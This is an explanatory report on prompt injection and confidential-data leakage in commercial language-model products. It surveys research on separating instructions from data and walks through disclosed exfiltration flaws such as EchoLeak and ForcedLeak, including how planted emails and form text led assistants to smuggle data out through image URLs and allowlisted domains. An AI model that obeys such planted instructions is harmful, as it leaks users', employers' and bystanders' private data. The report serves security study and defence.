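# Prompt injection and the leakage of confidential data in commercial products built on language models

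## What prompt injection is and what an assistant can leak

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The operator is the company that runs the product around the model, and the user is the person typing into it. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, document stores, customer databases and payment systems. These connections give the model access to private data and also to text that strangers may have written. An injection may only spoil an answer, or it may lead to exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

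### How a product assembles the context

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no record between calls, so the software around it has to send everything relevant each time. All the text a model receives in one call is its context.

The developer of an office email assistant writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. It might set the tone, list the available tools and rule out legal advice. When a user asks for a summary of the week's messages from suppliers, the software joins the system prompt and the request and passes them to the model, which responds with a call to the mail search tool. The software runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the end of the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The model may then request an attachment or a calendar entry, and the software adds each result in the same way until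 the model produces the summary. A model that can call tools like this, whether to search, send mail, run code or make payments, is an agent.

By the end, the context holds the system prompt, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results. The company has reason to trust the first two. Suppliers, or somebody else who knew the email address, wrote the rest. That part is untrusted content, meaning any text or image that someone other than the operator or the user could have written or altered. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments a model processes. Developers put labels between the pieces, but the labels become part of the same sequence. A model cannot reliably work out from that sequence whose instruction carries authority.

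David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025. The tool tells a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, then adds the CV. One candidate has hidden text in the file that tells the model to approve the application for interview. Candidates who try this in practice often use white text on a white page, which the recruiter doesn't see but the model still receives. If the model obeys the text, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The candidate had no login to the system, and the recruiter made no mistake that training could correct, since the tool is meant to read strangers' CVs.

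### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places the instruction in content the model later reads, such as an email, web page or file. In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction that conflicts with the developer's, as when a customer gets a shop's support assistant to print its system prompt. The user is then attacking the operator, who can at least require a login and close an abusive account. An indirect injection lets an outsider attack the user, the operator or both, and the operator has no such control over the author of a web page.

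Jailbreaking is something else. There a user wants help that the model's developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and looks for a way round the refusal. Willison complains that many people now use "prompt injection" for this as well, because they hear the phrase as "injecting prompts" into a model. The mix-up has a practical cost. Training a model to refuse forbidden requests does little against injection, because an injected request can be perfectly ordinary. Forwarding an email is exactly what an assistant should do when its user asks. The request becomes an attack only because of who wrote it, and no list of forbidden topics covers that. (An attacker can combine the two, using a jailbreaking technique inside injected text.)

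Direct injection became known first. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported it to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month a Twitter user, himbodhisattva, asked publicly whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old web attack in which text from a form runs as a database command. The tweet used the term "prompt injection". The problem became more widely known in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task to follow an instruction in the text it was supposed to translate. Willison named the problem prompt injection that month, after SQL injection. He has since written that he coined the term, though he quoted the May tweet on his blog in 2025.

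Academic work followed within weeks. In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied attacks on GPT-3 and distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the task with another, from prompt leaking, where the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. Both attacks required the attacker to type into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, showed that an attacker could instead reach users remotely by planting instructions in material a model was likely to retrieve. It demonstrated such attacks on several systems, including some built on GPT-4. This method, called indirect injection, has been the larger worry for businesses ever since, because nearly every useful connection to an assistant brings in text from outside.

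### What can leak, and whom it hurts

A model can gain access to confidential data in several ways, and a leak often harms someone other than the person using the assistant.

| What can leak | How the model comes to have it | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The developer puts them in every context | The operator, who loses business rules and shows attackers which tools exist |
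| Conversations and memory (notes a product keeps between sessions) | The software resends earlier messages and adds the notes | The user, and anyone the user has discussed |
| Connected mail and files | Search tools fetch them during a task | The user, the employer, and correspondents who may never have used the assistant |
| Other customers' records | A support or sales tool queries a shared database | Customers with no part in the exchange, and the operator who has to answer to them |
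| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | They sit in mail, code and settings files, sometimes in the system prompt itself | The account's owner, and everyone whose data lies behind the login |

A leaked system prompt is usually the least serious kind of leak. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. This embarrassed Microsoft but didn't expose users' private data. Such a leak is more serious if the prompt contains a password, or if the developer relies on a rule in the prompt to keep customers from seeing each other's data.

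Even a small leak of credentials can be serious, because they can give an attacker access to other accounts and data. Willison gives the example of an email that gets an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to an outsider and then delete them from the inbox. The user could lose accounts that had no connection to the assistant, and the deletion would remove the most obvious trace of how it happened.

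Whether a support assistant can leak other customers' records depends largely on whose permissions its tool uses. If it queries the customer database with the operator's own access, any customer who tricks the assistant can use that access. If the database releases only the records of the customer who has logged in, the same trick gets the attacker nothing they could not already see. Security engineers call the first kind of assistant a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. David C thinks this is a better way to understand prompt injection generally than the comparison with SQL injection.

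### The lethal trifecta

An assistant that reads untrusted content can leak private data only if it also has access to that data and a way to communicate outward. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the outward route carries the data back to the attacker. Any tool that can make a web request provides such a route. So does loading an image or showing the user a link to click, since a web address can itself carry data to whoever runs the site.

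The NCSC's recruitment tool reads untrusted content and handles personal data, but in the agency's example it only returns a score. The hidden text can therefore get a weak candidate an interview but cannot send the other applicants' details anywhere. A firm that later lets the tool email candidates completes the trifecta without changing the model. The risk is easy to miss in a product review partly because each connection may look harmless when somebody proposes it.

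By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 products and features, from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, in which researchers had found weaknesses of this type. He notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That helps only where a single vendor controls the whole system. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, lets a user combine a mail tool from one supplier with a web tool from another, and neither supplier can see the combination. Sometimes a single connector supplies all three parts. GitHub's, for example, could read public issue reports, open private code and publish changes.

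The trifecta covers only data theft, though, and misses other damage. An agent can delete files or make a payment on an outsider's instruction without having any way to send data out. The trifecta also fits direct injection a little awkwardly, because the attacker's own message is the untrusted content and the chat window is the outward route. A public support assistant with broad database access therefore meets all three conditions even if it can't send data to anyone but the user.

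### Leaks that need no injection

An assistant can leak confidential data without prompt injection, in ways that even a perfect defence against injection would not prevent. A model may reproduce private text it memorised in training, which the software vendor Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists under information disclosure. Staff may paste passwords or client details into a chatbot, and these can appear later in conversations with users, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes. The company that runs the model may also mishandle the data its customers send.

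The best recent evidence on mishandling by providers comes from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reports that the company seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, a kind of digital bait, and found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web links and working Amazon Web Services keys to empty accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so a login with one showed that somebody had read the particular prompt containing it.

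Attackers had got into three hosting providers, the first by mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too. Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention, a promise that the provider will not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Moore, quoted by Constantin, wrote that such a flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

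Other leaks involved no break-in. The anoni.net community's Chinese-language digest, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes marketplaces where each request goes to the cheapest seller, who can open the request log and read and keep the customer's prompt. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to test servers the researchers had set up. The digest also reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those flagged to prohibit data collection or retention.

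OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to outside firms that run the models, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter stated that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

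The two million prompts do not give a breach rate, because one compromised provider exposes every prompt that passes through it. The method also undercounts theft, because it cannot detect a thief who copies a prompt but never uses the bait. The web links are weaker evidence than the keys. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said in response to OpenRouter's report that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and automatically visited some of those links. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, MiniMax found no prompts or responses disclosed to third parties beyond those visits, and has since switched the mechanism off on the routes it identified. The visits were still a privacy failure for customers who had chosen zero retention, but they are very different from a thief trying stolen keys.

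### How practitioners rank the risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks that many developers use. Its current list for language-model applications, released in August, puts prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection has led the list three years in a row. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth to third.

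OWASP ranks prompt injection first on the basis of expert judgement; by recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have mostly found easier ways in. Some injections may also be recorded only as disclosures, the outcome they cause. A company that finds customer records in the wrong hands may never learn that a planted instruction caused the leak. Practitioners' concern about disclosure closely matches the incident record, but the ranking does not show how many of those incidents began with an injection.

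## Why language models do not keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that developers now know how to prevent. Their method relies on a boundary between instructions and data inside the database, and a language model has no such boundary.

### How databases solved the problem

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website lets visitors look up an order by surname, and a careless developer has written the site to paste whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. The database engine reads the whole command as code, including the visitor's input. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can therefore change the command and perhaps retrieve every customer's orders.

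A parameterised query keeps instructions and data apart. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the surname goes. The database engine determines the command from this template and treats the surname, which arrives separately, only as a value to look up. If a visitor types SQL, the engine searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The developer doesn't need to detect or anticipate malicious input, because nothing in the placeholder can run as a command.

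A language model turns each token in its context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, combines information from across the whole sequence, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The developer's rules and a stranger's email both influence the output through this one calculation, and in a standard model a token has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Labelling the email, or training the model to give it less authority, only changes how likely the model is to follow instructions in it. The model has no equivalent of the step in which a database engine fixes a command before it receives the data.

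### The confusable deputy

David C based the NCSC's December 2025 argument on this difference. SQL injection and prompt injection look alike because both let an attacker's data act as an instruction. Engineers could cure SQL injection by enforcing a distinction the database already made between commands and values. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, marking the data and training models to prioritise the developer's text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. These methods can make an attack less likely to work, but none separates instructions from data as a parameterised query does.

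The post prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, but notes that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on before it uses its privileges. A language model has to infer this from text the attacker may have written. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot eliminate the risk. Ordinary code outside the model should limit what the system can do, and a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

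The choice of comparison affects what a buyer expects. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) puts prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection and confused-deputy attacks. That is reasonable for a catalogue of weaknesses, but a security team could take it to mean that a similar fix exists. SQL injection peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and became rare after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. A wave of prompt injection breaches might not end that way, since developers have no equivalent default to adopt.

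The lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data doesn't prove that a model can't learn one, though. Nobody builds grammar into a language model either, and models learn it very well from examples. How well they have learned the distinction between instructions and data has to be measured.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the first formal definition. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short unrelated request. The separation score is the average difference between what the model produces when the probe sits with the data and when it sits with the instructions:

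sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *D* measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs together produces the same distribution of outputs in both cases, so it scores zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers used an approximate measure. Each of their 9,160 test cases has a harmless probe with a one-word answer, such as the name for a group of crows, which is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe. They take the cases where the word appears when the probe is given as an instruction, and the score is the percentage of those where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. If a model answers 80 probes as instructions and still answers 60 of them as data, it scores 25%.

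Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without treatment. More capable models did no better, and GPT-4 (20.8%) did worse than GPT-3.5 (56.6%), perhaps because weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once. The researchers then tried several remedies. The averages below cover the seven openly available models. Utility is the share of probes a model answered when they were genuine instructions.

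| Treatment | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Choosing the best of several prompt templates | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Adding tokens found by numerical optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but the models became much worse at following real instructions. In GPT-4, however, a prompt that marked out the data raised both utility and separation, the latter to 95.3%. But GPT-4 had helped to generate the test cases, and it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored.

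These scores may somewhat understate how well the models separate instructions from data. The tests put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to obey users. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that searching for a single word can also overstate obedience, because the word may occur inside a longer one or the model may quote the probe without following it. The results are good evidence that models of that generation did not learn to separate instructions from data just by becoming more capable. But those models are now old, so the results provide little evidence of how often a current product fails.

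*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that these failures occur because models identify the source of a text far more by its writing style than by its label. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for different roles, such as user or tool output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then gave several models text that was labelled as tool output but read like a user's message. The classifier put the probability that this text was tool output below 20%.

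This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is only a correlation, but in a separate test on jailbreaks, rewording the text to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Style therefore seems to be a cause of the attacks' success. A model that relies on style can refuse the attacks it saw in training and still obey an unfamiliar one.

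A natural response is to build the label into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, and an outsider's text cannot change that decision. After ordinary fine-tuning, models with this change separated instructions from data better than standard models with the same training, by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

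A model can have a reliable signal that a piece of text is data and still sometimes obey the text. ASIDE only makes the distinction easier for the model to learn, whereas a database engine can't execute a value in a parameterised query at all. The experiments also covered single exchanges in which every role was known in advance, a simpler setting than an agent's long series of tool calls.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

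Several papers from 2026 try to show that no amount of training or filtering can fully prevent prompt injection, but their theorems are narrower than their titles suggest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has it if decisions such as whether to refuse or call a tool depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how somebody has encoded it. They then ask how accurately anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

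½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is unavoidable at the level of single tokens: depending on the model, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also turned up in ordinary users' messages. Training can't cover the remaining risk completely, because it uses a finite number of examples and there are endless ways to rephrase or encode a request. The proof concludes that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property.

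The theorem applies only if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations, no tamper-proof mechanism separates them, and the model's own calculation makes the control decisions. It does not apply if a separate program authorises tool calls, or if the architecture stops untrusted text from reaching the part of the calculation that makes those decisions. Even where the theorem applies, its step about finite training would hold for almost any system that learns from examples. That step shows that nobody can certify the model, not that the model fails. Both small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused all five attacks.

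Semantic-faithful control is also an imperfect stand-in for resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every injected request, however an attacker encoded it, would satisfy the definition. The paper lists ASIDE among the designs that the theorem does not cover, but attacks on ASIDE models still succeed.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. They prove, with every step checked by computer, that no wrapper can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold. A series of safe prompts can then approach a prompt that is exactly on the threshold and so isn't safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly,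 it must also leave the unsafe prompt unchanged.

The theorem assumes a space of prompts in which one can move smoothly from safe to unsafe, whereas real text consists of separate tokens. It does not cover training, changes to the model, or filters that reject suspicious prompts outright. Its basic form applies only to borderline prompts, and extending it to clearly unsafe ones requires a further assumption about how steeply danger rises near the threshold. The paper does include a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This loses information, but the loss matters little if one of the two prompts was an attack.

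Checking outputs also has limits. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume a model that could produce any finite string. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do a certain thing when run generally isn't. Any filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. But a monitor that sees every action and can stop it before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions, such as sending mail outside the company.

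Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no lower limit on the average error rate, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings that nobody ever sends. This is somewhat reassuring for everyday use, but less so for security, because attackers search for the mistakes. The relevant error rate is the one they achieve after searching, which cannot be calculated from the theorems.

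### When content is supposed to give instructions

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would face a further difficulty, because some tasks require it to follow instructions in the data. A user may ask an assistant to work through a list of requests from a colleague, or a coding agent may have to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation. A model that ignored every instruction in outside content couldn't do these tasks.

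Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval is real, which no test for hidden commands can determine. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two widely used injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5. When the user had authorised only reading, a model trained to resist injection replied to 88% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the original model. This was one model tested on synthetic emails, so such training may not usually make models worse,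 but the result does show that learning to ignore typical injections is different from learning who may authorise what.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent can face a trade-off between blocking attacks and carrying out genuine requests. Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an approval is genuine and one in which an attacker has invented it. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering either error raises the other by the same amount. This applies to a product only if such pairs of situations exist there. If the agent can distinguish them through a signed message, the company's records or a question to the user, the trade-off disappears for that request. Abdelnabi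 and Bagdasarian accept this, but expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Data can also do harm without containing any instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem whose solution could stop a large class of attacks, but warns that hostile data could still corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools. For example, an agent that pays an invoice with a false account number sends the money to the wrong person, even though the invoice contains no command.

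All this makes it hard even to define a secure agent. The classical standard, noninterference, would require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that this would rule out a calendar assistant built to tell people when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and external monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the hypothetical version wouldn't also reveal.

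Dongol proves, again with computer checking, that an agent is secure under this definition if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that a trusted planner fixes the steps beforehand, which excludes agents that choose every step as they go. It covers only leaks, not other harmful actions. Withdrawing tools also makes the agent less useful, which the definition doesn't measure. For example, an assistant that loses its mail tool when it reads a message can't send a reply.

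### Whether anyone can solve it in principle

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has become more pessimistic over time. In 2024 he expected that "someday" a researcher would work out how to separate the data and control paths, according to Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. By January 2026, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan called general safeguards impossible with today's models, though they admitted that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune. In July, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is known to be "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

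The first reader to comment on that post disputed the word "know", arguing that the paper behind the claim was about jailbreaks and that other architectures seem possible. The objection is fair, because the theorems on separation rule out guarantees for particular kinds of system but don't show that every possible language model must be vulnerable. Schneier's practical point holds up better, because a developer can keep lowering the failure rate but can never promise that it is zero.

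OpenAI likewise says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging" and, much like online scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained an automated attacker to find injections against its browser agent. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work and strengthens the protections around it, which it expects will reduce real-world risk.

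The comparison with scams fits the forged approval better than the hidden command. A human assistant who can't verify an approval faces the same trade-off as an agent, and redesigning language models wouldn't remove it. But a human assistant would rarely mistake a line in a stranger's CV for an order from the boss. That mistake comes from how current models process text, and better architectures could make it much rarer.

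## Reported flaws that let assistants leak private data

Security researchers have repeatedly made commercial assistants send private data to servers the researchers controlled. They usually told the vendor first and published their findings once the vendor had a fix. Their reports show what must fail in a finished product, besides the model obeying injected instructions, before data reaches an outsider.

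### The chain from planted text to stolen data

The published attacks have the same four parts. An outsider's text reaches the model, perhaps in an email or through a form on a company's website. The model has access to private data, because a user has connected a mailbox or the product keeps notes about the user. The model follows instructions in the outsider's text and picks out the data they specify. The data then leaves through an outbound path.

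A leak requires the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out) and a mistake by the model. A vendor can prevent the leak by removing any one of these, but an email assistant must read both strangers' messages and its user's own mail to be useful. Willison writes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of notes on such flaws, that the way to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove. In most of the cases below, the vendor had already tried to remove it, but researchers found a route the vendor had missed.

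### Why an image or a link can carry data

A web address can end in extra text, such as a search term, and the server that receives the request normally records the whole address in its log. If planted text gets an assistant to write a link to the attacker's site that ends in the user's home address, anyone who opens the link sends the home address to the attacker, whatever the site returns.

If the assistant presents this address as a link, the data leaks only when the user clicks on it. Many chat products also let the model include an image in its answer by giving the image's web address. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, which leaks the data without a click. The user may notice nothing, or at most an image that fails to load.

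An agent that can browse opens the address with its own web tool, without the user's browser, so the request usually comes from the vendor's servers and may leave no sign on the screen.

Vendors commonly strip outside links and images from an answer before displaying it. Many also set a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load images and other material from. Ordinary code enforces both measures, so instructions hidden in an email can't override them. But a filter can miss a link written in a form it doesn't recognise, and an attacker may be able to send data out through any unsafe site on the approved list.

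### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Both protections failed in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security start-up Aim Security, found it in January 2025 after about three months of studying how Copilot works. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the flaw.

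Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add material to an employee's mailbox by sending an email. The researchers sent one that touched on many common workplace topics so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it. When an employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot read the email together with the company's own material, followed the email's instructions and put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image.

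Microsoft had several safeguards against this:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. It missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it overlooked some less common ways of writing them.
- The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites. It allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would pass a request on to any other server.
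- Copilot normally cites the material it has used, which might have alerted the employee. The email got it to leave itself out.

The researchers who found EchoLeak called it a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click on anything or open the email, though the victim did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning the user's mail in the background, but Ravia says the email enters the context only when a question makes it look relevant. The difference is small for somebody who uses Copilot all day, but an employee who never used it was not exposed through this route.

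The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved for it, and details the product loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This data could be very sensitive, but the attack could not expose everything the employee had permission to open.

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it 7.5 (high). Neither score measures how often the attack works. According to GCVE (2025), a public register of vulnerabilities, both judged that an attacker could work remotely, without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be serious. Only Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data.

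Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It first tried in April, then found further problems around the flaw in May, Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw like this. It took that long partly because the flaw was new, and Aim needed time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the full fix and published on 11 June 2025. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

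There are no known victims. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, Aim said it knew of none who were affected, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June. Aim and the agency could report only what they knew about, so only Microsoft's statement supports the stronger claim that nobody was affected. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in *EchoLeak*, by which they mean that it worked on a product in general use.

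Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used, while Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls it an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right about the basic mechanism, but EchoLeak avoided the limitations of earlier attacks, which by Ravia's account either needed the user to direct the assistant to the malicious material or could take only very limited data. Aim, which sells protection for AI agents, had a commercial reason to stress the novelty, but the severity scores and Microsoft's months of repair work suggest that it didn't exaggerate the danger by much.

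### Approved sites that strangers could use

Later in 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a similar flaw with a simpler cause in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work with a company's records of customers and sales prospects. A stranger could plant an instruction through the kind of web form that conference visitors fill in to hear from a sales team. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak.

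The software stored the form's contents as a new sales lead. When an employee made a routine request for Agentforce to process that lead, the agent also read the planted instruction, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The agent collected email addresses from the customer database and included them in a request to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

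Salesforce had a content security policy, but its list of approved domains still included one that the company had let expire and that anyone could register. Willison writes that the researchers registered it and the leads' data arrived in their server's log. The requests would have seemed to a security team watching the traffic to be going to Salesforce.

Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected the list. From 8 September 2025 it also limited its agents to web addresses that each customer's administrators had approved. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the change was mandatory. Administrators had to approve every outside site their agents needed or risk disruption, so this fix, unlike Microsoft's, created work for customers.

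While it was preparing that change, Salesforce made Agentforce ask for confirmation before it updated a customer's contact details, cancelled an order or reset a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe these steps, dated 14 and 25 August, as precautions against prompt injection. The confirmations would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, because displaying an image isn't one of the listed actions. The advisories, which run to October 2025, have no entry for ForcedLeak.

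In April 2026 Capsule Security reported flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, that let an attacker extract company data by submitting text through a public form. Both vendors issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. The entry labels these events incidents, but it describes researchers' findings and mentions no theft from a customer.

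In other cases, the approved sites belonged to large, reputable companies. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email could get the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to a form the attacker owned. Willison noted in January 2026 that Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the flaw.

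Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files, could by default contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own. In January, the security company PromptArmor showed that the agent could upload the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's site. In May, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Although these emails went only to the user, they could contain external images, and opening an email could leak links that let the attacker download the user's files.

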